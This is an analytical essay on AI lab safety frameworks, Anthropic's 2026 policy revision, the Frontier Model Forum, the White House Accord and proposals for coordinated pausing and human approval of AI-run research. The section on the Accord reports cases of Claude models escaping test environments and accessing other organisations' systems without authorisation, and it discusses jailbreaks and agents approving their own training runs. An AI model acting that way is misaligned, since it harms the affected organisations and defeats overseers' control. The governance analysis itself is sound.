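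Firms kept an earlier promise less well. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide access. The Seoul record may look better partly because a document is much easier to deliver than access to an unreleased model.

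### What reviewers thought of the frameworks

The most recent broad review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to June 3. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of these concern safety frameworks, covering how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The other two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had neither signed nor published a framework.

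| Seoul signatory | Framework or draft by February 2025 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | What the index found or asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | Stop company leaders from overriding the internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | Unclear who can halt a release independently of executives |
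| Meta | Yes | C- | Set up audits of the framework |
| xAI | Draft | D | No procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision on release |
| Z.ai | No | D- | No published framework |
| Mistral | No | F | Publish a full framework |

The finding on xAI is the easiest to compare with the Seoul text, which required "explicit processes" for what happens when a model reaches a threshold. A threshold that leads to no decision fails that requirement, however well the company measures it. The criticism of Anthropic is less clear-cut because the signatories agreed only that "it should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold. A qualitative threshold could meet that standard if outsiders were able to apply it.

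These grades are the average of experts' judgments, and each expert could decide how much weight to give the indicators. Z.ai's D- was based largely on Chinese regulation, according to the Future of Life Institute, since the company had no framework of its own to grade. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models openly and leave customers to add the safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That might excuse weaker controls on how customers use a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, which promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, was still being told to do so in July 2026.

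A good grade for a framework also doesn't show that the company follows it. Companies choose their own thresholds, so a company that sets a low standard can easily meet its commitments, while a more ambitious one may miss its target and still be safer. A reviewer would need to see test results and internal decisions to tell these cases apart.

The index's most important finding for a pact is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous levels. All four had signed the Seoul commitments and met the deadline for a framework. Some now made their restraint depend on what competitors did.

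### Clauses tied to rivals

The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose rivals behave worse. Labs wrote such exceptions into their own frameworks, and Anthropic later broadened its exception. Its first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Under the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

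OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a similar exception with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does so only if one lab lowers its standards at a time. Two labs with this clause could not both have stronger safeguards than the other, and they might easily disagree about whose were stronger.

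Older versions of Anthropic's policy started with strong safeguards and allowed the company to weaken them if rivals fell short. The February 2026 version starts with more modest safeguards and requires Anthropic to strengthen them in certain circumstances. An appendix describes three of these circumstances.

If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has "strong evidence that all competitors" with such a model can make that argument, it will match them or do better, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

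The change of starting point matters most when a lab is unsure what its rivals are doing. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 50% chance that a competitor's safeguards are adequate. Under the old policy, it would probably have kept its own safeguards in place because it had weak grounds for relaxing them. Under the new one, the duty to match the competitor doesn't begin, because Anthropic lacks strong evidence that the competitor is safe. That duty depends on all competitors with a highly capable model, so a single secretive lab could stop it from ever taking effect. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies.

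The second scenario in the appendix resembles a conditional commitment but doesn't name the competitors. If several labs adopted the same clause, each could wait for evidence from the others instead of going first. A pact could help by giving them a common date and a way to confirm one another's safeguards.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Before the revision, Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't provide them in time, it would pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this promise and moved several of the stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them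 unilaterally".

The revision also removed a requirement directly relevant to automated AI research. Previously, once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make a strong argument of this kind once models reach a higher threshold.

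Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

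Anthropic had other reasons too. It had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also said the political climate had turned against regulation.

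GovAI describes another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a high threshold, because the announcement would have triggered very burdensome duties, perhaps including a pause. This is another reason to let outsiders judge whether a model has reached the threshold, but a weaker reason to drop the duties that follow.

Anthropic offered more openness in return. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. In April it clarified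 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though any company can do that without a policy.

The rule on approving a risk report shows how far the policy has moved from the Seoul promise. It lets Anthropic continue even when the risk from the industry as a whole is high, because stopping alone would make little difference. On a plain reading of the Seoul text, a company in that position should stop. Anthropic could reply that companies may define their thresholds using any "relevant risk factors", so it could count only the risk that its own models add. That reading is possible, but if every lab used it, each could find its own contribution tolerable even if the total risk was not.

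### The dispute over the revision

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset. Writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to think of the company as "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI adds that Anthropic did not correct that impression. Karnofsky is right about the policy's wording, but this also means that many people had credited Anthropic with a firmer promise than it had made.

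GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred that it be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Pausing would have required a sacrifice, so it would have shown the public and governments that the company took the danger seriously. Anthropic is unlikely to achieve the same effect by reporting that risk is high and carrying on.

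They also worried that other labs would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a possible feedback loop in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every lab more reason to loosen its commitments. The July index found that four labs had retreated, which fits the worry but doesn't establish that the others were following Anthropic, since they face the same competition and could have reached the same conclusion separately.

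Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to safety commitments from any lab. If that distrust spreads, a lab that intends to keep a difficult promise will find it harder to convince its rivals that it will.

The criticism intensified on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement accusing Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. *The MisAnthropic Statement* also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The accompanying announcement,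 *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), sets out the charges in more detail. One was that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

The signatories included people who want AI development to go as fast as possible and people who want to stop it, so they can hardly have agreed on what Anthropic should have done instead. GovAI's comparison of the two versions supports the word "weakened", but "quietly" is unfair for at least the February change, since Anthropic published its reasons the same day and news organisations covered them. The statement also criticises only one company, although the July index found the same retreat at four. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future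 of Life Institute, signed the statement even though his institute's index had given Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company. The two judgments are compatible because that grade was only a C+, and Anthropic could be the best of the group and still not be safe.

The organisers would reply that Anthropic deserves closer scrutiny because it markets itself on safety. That standard is reasonable for a company raising $81 billion from the public, but it is less useful for judging whether a lab can realistically keep a promise to pause when its rivals have made none.

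### A delay that no promise required

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No safety incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

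The delay complicates Anthropic's argument from February, because the company did slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, Anthropic would be giving up nearly half of it. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a single day's trading is weak evidence of how much a delay harms a company.

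However, Anthropic chose this delay itself and limited it to six weeks, while the old promise could have stopped the company indefinitely. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend on the choices of its developers and of the societies that govern them, including whether a developer is willing or required to hold a model back. Anthropic was willing to do so but not required to. It set itself a higher standard and will decide when it has met that standard. A rival deciding whether to slow down as well would have only Anthropic's word that the delay was real and that the company was not making up the time in other ways.

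Anthropic also announced a measure that applies directly to automated AI research. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The AI Futures Project's age rule is similar, but the group suggests nine months, about twenty times as long. Neither rule reserves any decision for a person. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as experimental and a small first step.

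### A norm, or a promise that gave way

The Seoul commitments arguably turned the practice of a few labs into a norm. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the summit. The other nine of the 12 frameworks came after it, several within days of the deadline. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped to shape those laws. Lawmakers might have acted anyway, but it is easier to require what the largest companies already do.

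The voluntary thresholds also led to some spending on safety. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against the theft of a model and its misuse for chemical and biological weapons, though it was unsure the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says its policy had pushed it to develop these protections. One company could provide them at a reasonable cost, and Anthropic kept them in 2026 when it dropped the promise to pause.

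The opposing reading is that companies abandon the thresholds they set for themselves once these become too burdensome. The best evidence for this is when Anthropic gave up its commitment. In February it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected that situation to come, before it had a model too dangerous to continue with. Competition was the main reason Anthropic gave, and it explains the clauses that make the company's stronger promises depend on other labs. Even a lab with no rivals, though, would have had trouble with unclear tests and with safeguards that no single company could put in place.

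Each reading is right about a different part of the Seoul text. The duty to publish a framework is easy to meet, anyone can see which firms have ignored it, and governments have been willing to turn it into law. The four leading signatories weakened the duty to stop, which depends on a lab's judgment of its own model and could make the lab lose its competitive position.

A rule on human direction would probably start like the first duty and become more like the second. A lab would give up little by signing it today, while its people still choose most of the research questions. If AI systems came to choose better questions than people do, the lab would give up more every month it kept the rule. Under terms like those agreed in Seoul, the lab could then decide that its approach had evolved and publish an explanation.

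## The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord as homes for a pact

Two arrangements already bring most of the leading American labs together, so a pact on human direction might not need a new organisation. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that AI companies set up in 2023 to work on safety. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a short document that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general. Either arrangement could house a pact only if it had the right members, someone to settle disputes, duties that members owe one another and penalties for breaching them. It would also have to cover how labs use AI in their own research departments.

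| Question | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Who decides? | A board of the members' representatives | Each company, with prompting from a White House task force |
| What do members owe? | Fees, participation and a published approach to risk | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight |
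| Is there a stated penalty? | No | No |
| Does it cover automated AI research? | Only as a capability to test for and report | Not by name |

### How the Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is legally a US trade association. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees and have representatives on its operating board, and it does not lobby. Its job is to identify good safety practices, support research, and help companies, governments and outside experts share information.

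To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page also require it to acknowledge the risks publicly, publish guidelines for managing them, have a review process that could delay a release, and fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a lab several months behind the leaders could still qualify. The criteria don't include a procedure for fining or expelling a member that stops meeting them.

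The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs. Judging by their titles, none runs a research department. They could negotiate a rule on approving training runs, but other people at their companies would have to follow it.

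The Forum's nearest thing to a pact is an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), threats from people trying to steal models or tamper with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples of those capabilities include "model autonomy", so a lab whose model had learned to run research by itself could report it under the agreement. But the category concerns what models can do, so a lab could tell the other five that its model was able to plan a month of experiments without mentioning that the model had been doing so since the spring. The annual report mentions no penalty for withholding information.

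The Frontier Model Forum's members treat automated AI research as a risk worth measuring. In an April 2025 technical report that draws mainly on their practices, the Forum lists it among the capabilities that developers typically test for, alongside help with weapons of mass destruction and sophisticated cyberattacks. The Forum has published much less on how a lab should manage such research once it begins. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs up to July 2026. Six deal at least partly with biological threats, and none has a title about automated AI research. The closest are a January 2026 brief on monitoring models' written reasoning and a June brief on security practices for AI agents.

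The Forum's work on biology is still useful to anyone drafting a pact, because it shows labs moving towards a shared threshold. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about when a model's biological abilities may call for more tests or stronger safeguards. The labs' thresholds for automated AI research are far apart, and the Forum could try to narrow the gap in the same way. But a brief that only described when a lab "may" need to act would leave each lab free to do nothing when its model crossed the threshold.

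The Forum is also good at turning vague terms into something people can score. It is taking comments until December 21, 2026 on a method for comparing jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

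Members could do the same for human direction. They could score a research project on who chose the question, who approved the training runs and who judged the results. To test this definition, assessors from different labs could score the same ten project files. If they disagreed about whether a project was human-directed or AI-directed, the definition would need more work before anyone put it in a contract.

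### Using the Forum to set disclosure norms

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress suggest a role for the Forum that demands less of its members. They want employees of frontier labs to press their leaders to publish more technical information, and to rebuild the norm of publishing it across the industry through bodies such as the Forum. Labs used to be more open. In 2020 OpenAI published details of the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model, and in 2022 Google published research on how a model's abilities depend on its computing, data and design.

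The Institute for Progress thinks labs can manage the commercial and geopolitical concerns, because most frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand these industry-level measures. Anthropic seems more worried about disclosing its own figures, judging by its redactions to METR's report.

In March 2025 the Forum proposed a compromise for biological safety tests, under which labs would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. For automated AI research, labs might publish the share of research questions that people had chosen and show the underlying records only to auditors. Rivals could then see if a lab's share fell, though no lab would be obliged to keep it high. Rivals would also have to trust the number, which each lab would have an incentive to inflate.

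### What the Forum would have to change

To administer a binding rule, the Forum would need a contract in which each member promised the others to follow it. Its briefs describe good practice, and a member that ignores one breaks no promise. The members would also have to make sure that antitrust law allows rivals to police one another's research.

Someone other than the Forum's board would have to hear complaints. Suppose OpenAI accused Google of letting agents approve their own training runs. Google has a seat on the board, and even if its representative stepped aside, the other five would come from companies that might gain if Google had to slow down, or that might be doing the same thing and prefer not to set a precedent. The founders planned to bring in outsiders, writing in the Forum's *Our purpose* that they would set up an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds. The Forum's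 current summary of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board. A panel to settle disputes would need more independence than an advisory board, because the member companies would have to accept its decisions.

The Forum is also very small for this job. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Similar assessments of each of the Forum's six members twice a year would take 132 weeks of work, enough to occupy two and a half teams full time. If the Forum spent its whole revenue on them, it would have $250,000 per assessment and nothing left for its other work. The members could easily afford more, but one unhappy with an assessment could threaten to cut its fees. The contract would therefore have to set fees in advance for as long as the pact lasts.

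Expulsion would be the easiest penalty to write into a pact, but it would be a weak deterrent. An expelled lab would save its fees and lose the other members' warnings about jailbreaks and attackers. Losing those warnings might also make everyone else less safe, since an attacker could steal a powerful model from the expelled lab with a trick the other five already knew about.

The Forum's admission criteria are also a problem. It requires a track record of safety, which makes sense for a body whose members swap advice and sensitive information. But a pact most needs to include the labs that the others don't trust. Even if the Forum let such labs sign the contract without making them full members, they would have little reason to accept an enforcer that their rivals own.

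### What the Accord requires

The Accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, along with Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Much of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

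Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to four layers of controls and audits. For example, if a model tries to break out of its test environment, the lab's internal controls should detect or block the attempt. An internal team should make sure those controls work and that the lab fixes any fault. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check the same things. Finally, an independent committee of the lab's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the lab has dealt with the problem.

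The example resembles incidents that companies had already reported. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. The Accord accordingly requires controls to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and to monitor their capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It contains nothing specific about AI systems doing AI research.

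The Accord is a pledge under which the signatories owe one another very little. Its opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas a pact would make each company answerable to the others for its conduct. The auditors report to the audited company's own board. Their findings don't go to the government or to another signatory under any of the four layers, so Google might never learn that OpenAI had failed an audit, let alone be able to complain about it.

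The text also doesn't set out a penalty. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the Accord isn't legally binding and names no auditors. Trump called it morally binding, which presumably means that a breach would damage a company's reputation if it were discovered.

Two provisions could strengthen the Accord later. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices as models improve, so they could add a duty without negotiating a new document. They also acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but set no date or condition for doing so.

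### The December deadlines

The Accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed on several at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how and when it will put its technical controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

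The companies could meet all of these deadlines without showing that their controls work. Stan (2026) reported on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also slightly odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply, and its board committee may hold its first review on the day the standards take effect. The committee could then check that the right people were in place, but it would have hardly any results to look at.

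These are early but necessary steps. If the Seoul commitments are any guide, most of the labs will meet these deadlines but may not fix the problems auditors find when doing so is expensive.

### Adding human direction to the January standards

The Accord's wording leaves some room for a clause on human direction. Its controls apply during training as well as after release, and it lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats only as examples. The duty to keep models out of technical systems also helps, because a lab's own computing cluster is a technical system. If an agent started a large training run without approval, the lab could reasonably call that unintended access.

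The clause could therefore be an access control. No AI system would be able to start a training run above a stated amount of computing, or change a safeguard, until a named employee had approved it. The software that assigns chips to jobs would block any large job that lacked the employee's credential. An auditor could test this by submitting an unapproved job and seeing whether it ran. The clause would not cover research agendas, because an agent can choose a research question without gaining access to anything new.

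Drafters could borrow from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which discusses the principle that AI should not improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that it is still unclear what counts as meaningful approval. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate the work. A standard could apply this to approvers by requiring anyone who signs off on a training run to be able to explain it. The paper also recommends tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse a lab's computing power, which could catch a run that the approval check missed.

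The administration has shown some interest in the wider problem. At its first meeting, in October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks that covers "model control" as well as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. If that report treated unsupervised AI research as a control problem, a company that wanted the clause could cite it.

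But the companies would have to move quickly, with 59 days, including the holidays, between the December meeting and the January deadline. They could draft a two-sentence rule in that time, but would probably need longer to agree on how much computing makes a training run "large", since a threshold that covers every run at one lab might miss most runs at another. The December plans also seem narrower than the Accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that describes controls to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", but no equivalent controls for research decisions.

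The biggest uncertainty is whether the six companies will share a standard. The White House said they would have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which could mean one minimum for all six or a separate one that each company writes for itself. If each writes its own, OpenAI could include the clause and Meta could leave it out, and both would meet the deadline. OpenAI would then be at a disadvantage for keeping people in charge, which is what a pact is supposed to prevent.

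### Whether White House backing would help

The best argument for the Accord is that the White House has reached companies the Forum has not. Neither xAI nor Nvidia is on the Forum's member list. xAI is an especially useful addition because its safety framework got the lowest grade of any American lab's in the Future of Life Institute's July index. The companies also signed despite disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is. Zuckerberg called the result a start and something "the whole industry could come to", quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

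A president can also bring together company leaders with the authority to change how their research departments work. Five chief executives and OpenAI's president signed the Accord. The government can then follow up on what they signed. The commitments had no dates for two months, until one meeting with officials produced five dates. A company that hopes for federal contracts or favourable rules has reasons unrelated to safety to attend such a meeting.

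This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Accord committed its signatories to so little. Several already had safety teams and outside evaluators. Their willingness to sign a document with no penalty is little evidence that they would accept one that let a rival take them to arbitration. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, did not sign even on these terms.

The case against the Accord is that the administration wants companies to move fast and supervise themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the day of the signing, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to "stifle" AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president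 advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A government with these views is unlikely to press anyone to automate less. It might even resist a proposal from the companies themselves to do so, particularly if it thought China would gain.

The signatories don't agree on what the Accord is for, either. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the Accord could make a stricter pact less likely, because a lab could cite its auditor as a reason to reject any further limits.

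These objections count heavily against using the Accord to slow AI research, but less against an approval rule, which wouldn't limit how many experiments the agents ran. A White House that dislikes limits on speed could still support the rule as a security measure, much as it supports controls against hacking. If human approval delayed research a lot, the rule would become harder to defend, and the administration would probably side with whichever company complained.

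The two arrangements could also divide the work. The Forum has the experience to define human approval and test whether assessors apply the definition consistently, but xAI and Nvidia aren't members. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both groups and could bring the Forum's definition to one of the Accord's regular meetings, where the White House could press the other two to accept it. The Forum hasn't started on a definition, so January is almost certainly too soon to add one to the standards, and a later update is more realistic. If Congress eventually turned the Accord into law, it could copy a rule that labs had already tried.

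## Who has to sign, and what puts the limits into force

Whether labs build a pact on the Forum, the Accord or something new, they have to decide who must sign it and what triggers its limits. The two choices affect each other. A lab will accept stricter limits if the rivals it worries about accept them too, but each additional signatory also has to agree on when the limits begin.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

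In *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if two conditions held. First, developers must have systems to verify that others around the world have slowed or stopped, and that no bad actor is secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead. Second, other developers at or near the frontier must verifiably slow or pause.

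The word "expect" makes this a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour. If Google paused and Anthropic carried on, Google could say the forecast was wrong, but it would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken a promise.

The essay also lists what a credible pause would need:

- several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, that agree to stop under the same conditions
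- a way for each lab to verify that the others have stopped
- a trigger for the pause
- a condition for lifting it
- someone to adjudicate

Anthropic didn't fill in any of these. The condition for lifting the pause is easy to overlook, but without one, the lab that would gain most from restarting will probably be the first to argue that the danger has passed, and the others will have no agreed test to check that claim against.

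Verification may be the hardest requirement to meet. Anthropic points out that detecting a secret AI project is much harder than detecting violations with other technologies, and verifying that none exists is a higher standard still. Arms control regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that long. A pact on human direction would require less proof than a pause, since labs could keep training as long as they showed who had approved each run.

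Anthropic could also pause immediately on its own. It argues that this would achieve much less, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider public deliberation it thinks is missing.

### The July statement

On July 28, employees of several labs asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic had found such tools missing. The employees' short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down on its own. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026).

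The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, in a launch-day copy of the list. Anthropic's employees supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. That left 18 for all other labs combined, including Chinese ones. Willison recorded a total of 1,324 by early August.

The signatories were a small share of the companies' staff, about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. But they included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Some of these people run research departments, which the Forum's board members apparently do not, and they could put an approval rule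 into practice.

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously absent. Meta was divided. Its chief scientist signed, and on the same day Mark Zuckerberg described the rival labs' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

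The statement's signatories asked for tools because they could agree on little else. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with third-party support. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest to calling for a pact, since he wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. The signatures are weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

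Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, thinks the statement is too weak. In a clause-by-clause critique, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares liked the warning that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it. But he found the opening claim that a better future "is not guaranteed" far too mild when experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed like that about it. He also saw little use in "security measures" once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

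Mowshowitz agrees with that wording but thinks far fewer people would have signed the statement if it had included the word "stop". He also thinks security and oversight help somewhat, even if they aren't enough. Soares's version would have been more candid about the danger, but it wouldn't have been much more help to anyone drafting a pact, because neither version specifies who must stop or when.

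### Coordinated pausing

An older proposal goes further into the mechanics. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which one lab's test results can pause several labs. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, meaning that it shows a dangerous capability, its developer pauses certain research and development.
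3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Under the safety frameworks that labs have published, a failed test mainly affects the lab that ran it. Notifying the other labs and having them pause too addresses the paused lab's main worry, that its rivals will overtake it in the meantime. The scheme also includes two items from Anthropic's list, a trigger and a condition for lifting the pause.

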